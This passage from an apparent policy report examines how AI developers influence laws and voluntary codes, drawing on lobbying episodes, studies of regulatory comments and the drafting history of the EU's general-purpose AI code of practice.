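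### Industry's influence on laws

Companies lobby over laws as well as codes. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a British MP said that "intense lobbying" had blocked an earlier Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, despite support from four in five Americans. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and he may have had reasons other than the lobbying.

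People also move between the two sides. In a letter to the AI minister, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for a Californian state agency. Because so few specialists are available, officials who implement a law may consult people who helped advise on it.

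The most detailed example of a developer's influence is a bill that Anthropic drafted and pitched to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

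*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that under the bill, a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, two of the main subjects of SB 53.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator hoping for more work would still have a reason to avoid displeasing its client. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If they found the danger on the third day of an assessment lasting 20 working days, the deadline would not require them to tell the government for several weeks.

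The draft angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that the draft might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. The first point has some force, because in June officials had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. If the bill's test became the only way to block a model, they would lose that quicker route.

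Hashim's fear that a weak law would prevent a stronger one resembles Olney's advice to the railway president in 1892. But the draft does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Congress has not adopted it and no policy has changed. It would also put regular outside evaluation into federal law, whereas the September Joint Commitment relies on the companies' promises.

Anthropic defended most of its proposal. Bot Mutiny reported that a spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies" from a framework the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as known for promoting safety but now on the defensive. Anthropic promised a revision within four days of publication. It said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked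 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The White House never had to publish its framework, and the critics could make these objections only because somebody leaked the draft. Congress, however, cannot enact Anthropic's text without introducing it as a bill, which opponents can read and legislators can propose to amend.

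## Do written comments inform governments or let industry steer them?

A request for comment on a draft code gives opponents a chance to object before the text is final. But few people have the resources to reply in detail or to check what everyone else has sent. Written comments could therefore inform officials or let the richest companies steer them. Most research on this question concerns American federal agencies, which publish most of the comments they receive.

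### Steering by volume

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner defined information capture as the use of excessive information, and of the burden it places on others, to gain control over regulatory decisions. A company can gain influence this way, without bribing or even persuading officials, by supplying so much information, or such technical information, that officials and rival participants cannot check it.

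US agencies must consider comments on a proposed rule, but there is no limit on how much anyone may send. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length, margins and font size of written arguments, so lawyers have to decide what matters before a judge reads them. Wagner calls the lack of similar limits on comments "filter failure".

A company with engineers, lawyers and a lot at stake can keep sending comments, memos and petitions for as long as a rule is under discussion. Public-interest groups have to read all this material before they can answer it, and their donors may lose interest in a dispute over technical details, so some groups drop out. Officials then have a one-sided record and little time, and the company, now the only participant left, may sue them.

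According to Wagner, information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry and the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires intent, so a process could suffer from information capture without counting as regulatory capture under their test.

Suppose a developer answers the hypothetical 20-day measure with 400 pages of test logs and release schedules. Even if every page were accurate and relevant, a charity with two technical staff could not check the material before the comment period closed, and officials might rely on the developer's own summary.

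Wagner developed her theory mainly from rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. If it holds for AI, industry will supply more evidence than any other group, and its evidence will be the most technical.

### What commenters on AI policy cite

Tran and colleagues tested part of this prediction in November 2026. They studied 40 dockets from 10 federal agencies, each of which had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. After removing comments under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, they analysed 2,664 of the 13,698 comments. They used language models to extract the citations from each comment and checked samples by hand.

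Longer comments usually cite more sources, so the researchers compared commenters at equal length. They estimated that a business cites about four sources in a comment of typical length. The last column of this table is that figure multiplied by the researchers' ratios.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 9.6 |
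| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal and regulatory case. If so, counting the two separately makes industry's comments look less well sourced than they are.

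The researchers also looked for commenters citing their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made about 55 per cent of these self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so the practice was not limited to industry.

When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to preprints, papers released before peer review. The figure was 49 per cent for civil society organisations and 39 per cent for universities. A preprint may be sound, and in AI it is often the only version available. But an official who receives a company's unreviewed paper about its own product has only the company's word that the work is good. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

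They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which companies overwhelm officials with references, but they are weaker evidence against Wagner's version, for two reasons.

First, Wagner was concerned with total volume, which comparing comments of equal length leaves out. In the researchers' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore give officials about as many sources to check.

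Citations also leave out much of what only a developer knows. A company that describes its own security incidents or release schedule may cite nothing, yet rivals and campaigners are least able to check this kind of information.

The sample also has gaps. Tran and colleagues dropped short comments, which removed most private citizens. They included only dockets with a government response, which left out any consultation that officials abandoned, perhaps under pressure. Private meetings and phone calls do not appear in the data. Tran and colleagues acknowledge they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators. The study measures what commenters supplied, and a company could supply little and still get the outcome it wanted.

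The researchers also describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who widen officials' choices, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. This goes further than their data, because a campaign group can cite 40 sources in favour of a single option, and the data do not record which policies each comment supported.

### Whose comments change the text

Studies of influence compare what commenters asked for with what agencies did. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules but other commenters did not, and that businesses' influence grew with their share of the commenters.

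More recent work on financial regulation found a similar pattern. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 corporate governance rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the more than 6,600 letters it received about them. They traced each important change to the letters the agency cited when explaining it. For every three letters, public companies won roughly one more favourable change than academics did, after subtracting unfavourable changes.

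The companies' advantage remained when Du and colleagues controlled for the length and sophistication of the letters. The researchers think the agency probably gives some commenters more weight because of who they are and what they can do, such as challenge a rule in court.

They also used share prices, an unusual test, to check whether the companies' success served investors, the people the rules were meant to protect. When a company had won changes that favoured managers, its shares fell by an average of 0.7 per cent, relative to the market, over the three days around the final rule's release. Shares in the comparison companies rose by about the same amount. This suggests that investors thought the changes were bad for them. AI safety has no similar measure of what the public loses when a code becomes weaker.

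Other studies suggest agencies are harder to influence. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

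Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched 70,075 comments to 12,243 individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, proposed in Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest. Within a single set of rules, however, the difference was too uncertain to establish a link between comments and revisions. The agency also revised obligations at similar rates whether they had attracted supporters or opponents, so it does not seem to have decided by tallying the two.

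Commenters addressed 684 of the obligations, under 6 per cent, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. Fan and Yao did not measure how many relevant comments their software missed, so the true share could be higher. Still, the result supports their main argument that inequality begins before officials respond, because some groups are much better able to find the provision that matters and explain what is wrong with it.

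Smaller requests are also more likely to succeed. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important federal rules, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Commenters who asked only for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while those who asked for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often.

Studies that compare proposed rules with final ones miss any rule that an agency withdraws. Acs and Coglianese examined withdrawn rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. When companies had recently spent significant amounts lobbying an agency and opposed a proposed rule in their comments, the agency was nearly certain to withdraw it. The comments may have mattered mainly as a public sign of how hard the companies were prepared to fight.

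Commenters can also lobby the White House budget office when it reviews a regulation. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the office. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied during the review, but not when only public-interest groups did.

### Mass comment campaigns

Campaign groups sometimes try to counter industry's resources with large numbers of comments by asking supporters to send a prepared letter, but the results have been discouraging. Mendelson (2012) describes a Federal Communications Commission decision to allow more concentrated ownership of broadcasters. The agency kept its position even though it received over a million comments and 99.9 per cent of them were opposed. Tran and colleagues left mass campaigns out of their study partly because a 2022 study by Balla and others had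 found that such campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules.

Tran and colleagues reproduce two of the letters they removed, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small animation company. Both objected, in almost identical words, to OpenAI and Google asking for special exceptions to copyright law. They wrote that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment and were now competing with them.

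Officials may learn of a harm they had overlooked from the first letter in a public pressure campaign. By the thousandth, they also know that many people care about it, which *Policy Influence*, a study of such campaigns, treats as information in its own right. Officials deciding whether a code should cover copyright at all should know how many people object, but the letters would be little help in choosing between 10 and 20 days of testing.

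Large organisations and individuals also write for different purposes. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes long submissions from organised interests that appear intended to prepare for later litigation, and mass comments from individuals that contain little new information. An agency that judges comments only by their technical detail will therefore favour organised interests, even if it applies the same standard to everyone.

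### Why these findings can all be true

The studies count different things. Suppose officials publish the 20-day measure. A university sends 12 pages with 30 references supporting it, while a developer sends two pages, with no references, explaining that the measure would delay every release by four weeks. Officials cite both comments in their response and shorten the period to 15 days.

Tran and colleagues' method would show that the university supplied far more evidence. Love's would show two acknowledgements, only one of which came with the change the writer wanted. Yackee and Yackee's would show a success for business, and Fan and Yao's would show that officials revised an obligation two people had addressed. These results are consistent, but none shows whether 15 days is enough.

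The example also shows why a lack of citations should not reassure anyone about industry's influence. The developer's most persuasive statement was about its own schedule, which nobody else could document. If the statement was true, the comment informed the government as a consultation is meant to, but nobody could have used the university's 30 references to detect an exaggeration.

On balance, the evidence suggests that businesses have more influence than other commenters on at least some American rules. Their ability to sue, their lobbying and their knowledge of their own operations are at least as plausible explanations as the idea that they gain influence by flooding officials with research, which the evidence does not show.

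### Voluntary codes are different

These studies of influence all concern binding rules, and officials who consult on a voluntary code face different pressures. US agencies must respond to substantive comments on a proposed rule, while officials writing a voluntary code can usually ignore a good comment without explaining why. The courts did much to create the agencies' duty by interpreting the Administrative Procedure Act. Levin's *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* describes these interpretations as administrative common law in practical effect.

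Companies also have less reason to threaten a lawsuit over a code they are free to reject. If the threat of litigation explains much of business's success, as Du and colleagues suggest, most companies should have less influence over voluntary codes. Lawyers would also have less reason to put every argument they might later need in court into a comment, which should weaken Wagner's mechanism.

But a frontier developer can refuse to sign a voluntary code, and no university, campaign group or small software company can make an equivalent threat. Influence may therefore shift from the many businesses that could sue to the few developers whose signatures officials want. A study that put all businesses in one category would not show this shift.

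At least one finding about binding rules also seems to apply to voluntary codes. The agency that Fan and Yao studied did not simply count supporters, and neither did UK officials when they added the end-of-life principle to their voluntary cyber security code.

### Ten thousand answers to one request

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, a broad statement of the administration's AI policy. It received more than 10,000 comments in just over five weeks, compared with about 1,600 written submissions during the whole drafting of the EU code. One official spending ten minutes on each comment would have needed about 40 working weeks to read them all.

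The request showed the range of concerns well, from chip exports to artists' livelihoods, but was much less suited to settling any of them. Respondents could choose their own subjects, so two companies might both write about testing without addressing the same proposal, and officials would have to work out whether the companies disagreed.

The format also makes influence hard to trace. The White House published no draft before its July 2025 plan, so the public cannot compare the plan with an earlier version. A developer whose request appears in the plan may have persuaded officials or may have asked for something they already intended to do.

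This request probably supplied most of the comments that Tran and colleagues collected, since they downloaded comments in bulk from the federal research programme that handled it. Their results may therefore reflect this one consultation more than the total of 40 dockets suggests. Their model of the kinds of evidence cited in comments includes only 26 dockets.

### Questions that people can answer

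A full draft attracts more specific comments than an open request. The moderator of the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* said the US differs from many other developed countries by inviting comment on complete drafts, while those countries tend to consult particular stakeholders as they develop a rule. But readers may overlook most of the provisions in a long draft, as they seem to have done with the environmental rules. Officials can help by listing the measures they are least sure about and asking a separate question about each.

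Governments can also explain what they would find useful in comments. ACUS (2024) suggested that the White House budget office give agencies best practices for telling people, particularly those who do not usually take part, what makes a comment useful. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former environmental regulators in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

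A general request for data may still produce very little, as the UK government found when it asked about the costs of its cyber security code. Officials are more likely to get a useful answer if they ask for a number that the respondent already has. On the invented measure, they might begin with this question:

> How much time should outside testers have with a model before its release?

A developer could reply "adequate time", a campaigner could reply "as long as it takes", and officials would have learned nothing. They could instead ask developers:

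> For your last two major releases, how many working days passed between the final change to the model and its release? On how many of those days did outside testers have access? On which day did they report each serious problem, and how many hours did your staff spend supporting them?

Testers could answer a matching question about when they received access and what they had no time to try. Their answers would show whether 20 days would mean a real delay, and whether testers were still finding serious problems when their time ran out. The answers would not settle whether 20 days is right, because they would leave out problems that nobody had time to find. A small testing company could answer from its own records, without first reading hundreds of pages from developers.

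Officials should also ask who paid for the evidence. Tran and colleagues identified self-citations by matching commenters with authors' employers and with web addresses, a method that would miss a university paper funded by a developer. Officials should ask this of everyone, including testing companies and campaign groups, which have funders too. A financial interest does not make a result wrong, but officials can use it to decide which results most need an independent check.

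A second round of comments, limited to replies to points from the first, would make commenters answer one another. For example, a testing company could use its records of the last model it tested to dispute a developer's claim about delay.

Reply rounds take time, and they could make information capture worse if companies used them to send another 400 pages. Wagner's comparison with the courts suggests that officials could limit each reply to a few pages and require a short summary of any long submission, with page references to the evidence for each claim. Submitters would then do more of the sorting, and a group with two staff would be more likely to find the page it wanted to dispute.

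AI makes such limits more useful, because anyone can now produce a long, technical-looking comment with almost no effort. ACUS (2021) recommended ways to handle mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, including using technology to process them. AI can also help small groups. Fan and Yao suggest that civil society organisations could use it to find the deadlines, exemptions and duties in a draft that matter most to the people they represent.

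Asking better questions may not change who supplies the evidence. In Tran and colleagues' model, the number of citations varied far more between commenters than between dockets, even though the dockets asked about different subjects. This is only indirect evidence, because none of the dockets tested different wordings of a question. Officials could test this cheaply by sending two versions of a question to similar groups of respondents and comparing how many replies to each contain a figure that officials can check.

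## Do working groups and private workshops tilt a code towards developers?

Members of a working group have to answer one another, which written commenters rarely do. But members can also influence the text in ways that outsiders can't, which might favour developers for two reasons.

One way working groups and private workshops can tilt a code towards developers is by giving them access to the drafters. A developer that meets the drafters early, or in a small group, learns which of its arguments they doubt. If they doubt that 20 working days of outside testing is too long, for example, the developer can offer 15 and suggest wording on the spot. A charity that sent a written comment may never hear that the testing period was under discussion.

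The other is the threat to leave a code that needs signatures. A developer may not even have to make the threat aloud.

### The complaint about provider workshops

The EU code is the best test of whether access matters, because its drafters held workshops for providers alone and published three drafts. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argued that technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting and used them to weaken the code. The campaign group wrote the report with LobbyControl, using companies' lobby papers and interviews with insiders.

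Fifteen American companies were reportedly invited to the workshops, nearly half of the organisations on the list. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops. The AI Office had promised everyone minutes, but the group's sources said participants never received them.

The sources also said that the other participants could do little in the larger meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and could vote for each other's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. The Commission had said that participants could comment aloud. Both accounts may be true, because people could apply in advance for a speaking slot, though some deadlines passed before participants had seen the document under discussion.

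Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, said that when civil society organisations finally got their own workshop, officials told them only minor changes were still possible. Authors had similar complaints. Initiative Urheberrecht's *intellectual property for all* objected to "inexplicable special rights for AI providers" and to deadlines that a group could hardly meet without a legal department of several people.

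Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the charge, saying that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's announcement of workshops for providers only. The Commission could more convincingly have repeated the AI Office's original defence, that providers were the code's main addressees. Google had even complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

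Access may have become less equal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in late June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stages.

Unequal access shows that developers had a better chance to influence the code. Outsiders can compare the drafts to see whether the developers succeeded.

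### Three measures, four texts

The table follows three disputed measures through the drafting.

| Measure | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Off the compulsory list, but an example of other risks to look for |
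| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for some risks, under set conditions | Harder for a company to exempt itself | Required, with two exceptions |
| Copyright checks on datasets obtained from others | Due diligence | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |

Developers got much of what they wanted on discrimination and copyright. They made an early gain on outside evaluation but later lost part of it.

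### How discrimination left the list

The list of systemic risks matters because signatories must assess every risk on it. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs listed six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "may" identify others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance.

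The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had five compulsory risks, because the chairs merged automated research into loss of human oversight. They also added a second tier of risks that signatories would only have to consider. This commitment was slightly firmer than the first draft's "may", although Corporate Europe Observatory presents the split as a weakening. The more important effect of the split was that companies could ask the drafters to move a risk to the lower tier.

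According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for the code to loosen its requirement to assess discrimination risks. The chairs did so in the third draft, which required a provider to check for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

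The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a set process to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. This partly addresses the critics' concerns, but each company still makes the first judgement about whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

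The companies' request came before the change and matches it closely. However, there was a credible legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination is not specific to them, since a simple hiring program can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, so the chairs could reasonably have decided either way.

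The AI Office also had doubts about the list before the companies wrote their papers on the second draft. In a box in that draft, it suggested that the list might belong in the AI Office's own guidelines, since systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign the code. The chairs may have listened to Google and Microsoft, to the AI Office's lawyers, or to both.

### Outside evaluation moved both ways

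The second draft is unusually helpful on external assessment because the chairs explained their changes in it. Providers had told them that the field was still immature, that assessments could be unnecessary and onerous, and that a strict mandate might become a system of pre-approval. Other participants had insisted on mandatory testing before release.

The chairs responded by limiting the commitment. A company would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk. If a good-faith search found nobody qualified, the company could rely on its own assessment. The chairs added that companies were free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations. All of this favoured the providers, and the chairs gave their reasons publicly.

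The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards as a whole were considerably weaker in the third draft than in the first. But it welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment.

In the final round, the European think tank interface asked for third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final text similarly requires outside evaluation by default, with an exception for a failed search, and gives 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of the search period. Providers also kept a version of an exception they had gained in the second draft, for models similarly safe to one that has already been through the code's process.

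Microsoft's requests on related points had mixed results. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a paper from February 2025, the company objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to released models, along with time, engineering support and computing budgets. It wanted the code to recognise other methods, such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. The final text still requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a released model. But the chairs had removed all performance indicators from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), including one for granting this access within 30 days of a formal request.

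Microsoft also asked the chairs to drop a six-monthly review of each company's safety framework, which it thought would divert engineers into redundant paperwork. The final text requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The first draft had also asked for an annual review, so the final text reversed a later tightening, whether or not because of Microsoft's request, but kept a fixed schedule.

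### Copyright was the harder fight

One non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Microsoft asked the chairs in its paper to remove Measures 2.3 and 2.4 of the second draft, arguing that companies would have to prove their own compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google objected in similar terms. It describes the disputed measures as copyright checks on other firms' datasets and a requirement to ensure lawful access to protected works.

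The third draft replaced the checks on datasets with reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final copyright chapter has no separate measure on them. This is the clearest case of a developer asking for a removal and getting it two texts later.

The lawful access requirement fared better in the final chapter, where signatories promise not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls when they collect material from the web. They also promise to forbid infringing uses of their models in their terms of use, and to use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output, where the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts. Corporate Europe Observatory published its report before these last changes, which do not fit its account of obligations steadily weakening into suggestions.

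### What a matching request can prove

A change that matches a request was not necessarily caused by it. Developers made dozens of requests, so the chairs would probably have granted some of them even if they had ignored who was asking. A researcher who starts from the successful requests will therefore find influence whether or not there was any. Carpenter and Moss gave a similar warning about starting from who benefited from a rule. The same caution applies to interface and its four-week search, because the second draft already had an exemption for failed searches and four weeks is an obvious length to choose.

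A fairer comparison would list every request from every kind of participant and count how many succeeded, separating requests for clearer wording from those that would change what companies had to do. It would also have to separate the effect of the workshops from that of other channels, such as direct lobbying of governments. The German lobby register's entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) records that Microsoft sent its February paper to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025, after comments on the second draft had closed and a month before the third appeared. Germany had a seat on the AI Board, which would later assess the code.

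If Microsoft influenced the third draft, it may therefore have done so through a government rather than a workshop. Anyone may write to a ministry, but a large company is more likely to know which official to write to and when. Ending the provider workshops would not have stopped companies from approaching governments, and might have given them more reason to.

Developers still objected to the third draft. In April, Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed several improvements but found some provisions too complex, inflexible or beyond the Act. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve industry associations called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step". An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers, also argued that the draft went further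 than the Act's obligations. The companies' continued complaints prove little, since a company that is gaining ground still has reason to ask for more. The legal argument deserves more weight, because if the draft did exceed the Act, cutting it back was a correction.

The texts are good evidence that developers obtained important changes on copyright, and probably on discrimination, but they offer little evidence that provider workshops caused those changes. The history of outside evaluation also counts against any claim that the drafting moved in only one direction.

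In one place, the final code may require less than the law does. A member of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act requires providers to keep information about their models' energy consumption up to date, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate, and had no role in amending it. The European Ombudswoman announced an inquiry in *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* and requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026. If the Commission is right, a mistake or concession that survives the drafting may stay in the code until its next review.

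### What a threat to leave is worth

Developers openly threatened not to sign the code. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get them to sign.

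Weakening a code to gain one more signatory can reduce the total amount of testing. Suppose four developers would sign a code with 20 days of outside testing, and a fifth would sign only if the period were 10 days. If each releases one model, the stricter code produces 80 days of testing and the weaker one produces 50. The drafters should refuse the concession unless the fifth developer's model is much more dangerous than the others, or its absence would lead other companies to leave. If four of the five held out for 10 days, conceding would produce more testing, 50 days instead of 20.

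A threat is therefore much stronger when several companies make it together. Drafters also cannot easily tell a real threat from a bluff, and they find out only once the text is final.

A day after the EU published its code of practice on AI models, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. All three decided within three weeks. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would refuse, saying the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Google agreed to sign at the end of the month but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. OpenAI also signed.

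xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. It could do this because the European Commission published the code as three separately authored chapters. A company that disliked the copyright terms could leave them out without abandoning its commitments on safety, so the threat put less of the code at risk. The disadvantage is that drafters could not make a company accept terms it disliked in return for terms it wanted.

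Meta carried out its threat not to sign, despite the concessions made by then. Those concessions may have persuaded Google, which had also expressed doubts, but nobody outside the company can know whether it would have signed a stricter text. xAI rejected the copyright chapter, even though the drafters had made some of their largest concessions there.

The code is also still in place, and most leading Western developers remain signatories. Because the AI Act binds Meta anyway, Meta's refusal to sign harms the public less than it would have in the United States, and European officials can risk holding firm when a developer threatens not to sign. Both Meta and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment in September 2026, which had no announced means of enforcement. This suggests that they object less to signing commitments than to detailed terms backed by a regulator, though two companies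 are a small sample.

### When the likely signatories write the code

Companies that would sign the EU's 2018 code on disinformation also controlled its wording. The Commission set up a forum in which a working group of online platforms and advertising bodies wrote the code, and a Sounding Board of media organisations, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics advised on it.

In September 2018 the Sounding Board unanimously found that the text had no common approach, no meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives and no tool for enforcement, and concluded that it was not really a code of practice. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it the following month. The board had access to the text and was united in its criticism, but the companies did not need its agreement to sign.

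The opinion was still useful to officials because it publicly set out, in some detail, what the code lacked. In 2021 the Commission published guidance on how to strengthen the code, and a longer version with more measurable commitments followed in June 2022. But Twitter, then owned by Elon Musk, left in May 2023, a few months before the EU's Digital Services Act began to impose legal duties on the largest platforms. The Commission responded that Twitter would still have to obey the law.

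### A British working group that agreed nothing

A group whose members have opposing interests is harder for one side to control, but it may produce no text. In March 2023 the UK government asked the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), which is responsible for copyright policy, to produce a voluntary code on AI and copyright by that summer. The government hoped the code would help AI developers obtain training material while protecting rights holders. A developer that committed to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence. The government said it might legislate if the two sides failed to agree or companies did not adopt the code.

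The IPO brought together developers, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, and organisations that hold or look after copyright works, including the BBC, the British Library and the Financial Times. They had to settle when a developer needs permission to train a model on others' work. Rights holders wanted developers to ask and pay, while developers wanted wide freedom to analyse material they could lawfully read.

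Neither rights holders nor developers had much reason to compromise. The government had proposed a broad copyright exception for data mining in 2022 and then dropped it after protests from the creative industries, so rights holders could hope to do better under existing law than under a compromise. Getty Images was already suing Stability AI in London. Developers could hope that ministers would revive the exception, and could train their models in other countries in the meantime. The government's warning that it might legislate did little to bring them to an agreement, because each side could imagine a law it would prefer to the code.

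By February 2024 the government had accepted that the group would not agree an effective voluntary code, and ministers took over the talks. In December 2024 they opened a public consultation, favouring a rule that would let developers train on works unless the owners had reserved their rights. Creative industries objected strongly, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to amend a data bill to require transparency from developers. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not settle whether developers could train on works without permission, but required ministers to report on the issue.

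The developers did not get a code tilted towards them, which is a point in favour of mixed membership. But a deadlock can suit whichever side prefers the status quo. While the group talked, developers could keep training models abroad, and rights holders kept their legal claims but gained no practical way to discover who had used their work. For a safety measure such as the 20 days of testing, a deadlock would usually favour the developers, because without a code they can release their models when they like.

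The EU's chairs faced much the same dispute over copyright and finished a chapter within a year. They consulted both sides but did not need the consent of either. As a result, xAI refused to sign the chapter and authors complained. When a drafter can decide after hearing everyone, no single member can block the text, but developers can still refuse to sign it.

### Forty years of negotiated rulemaking

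American agencies have tried a more formal version of the working group, called negotiated rulemaking, since the early 1980s. An agency forms a committee of those a planned rule would affect, such as companies, environmental groups and state officials, and joins it as a member. The committee tries to agree on a text. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, agreement must normally be unanimous, and the agency still publishes the proposal for public comment.

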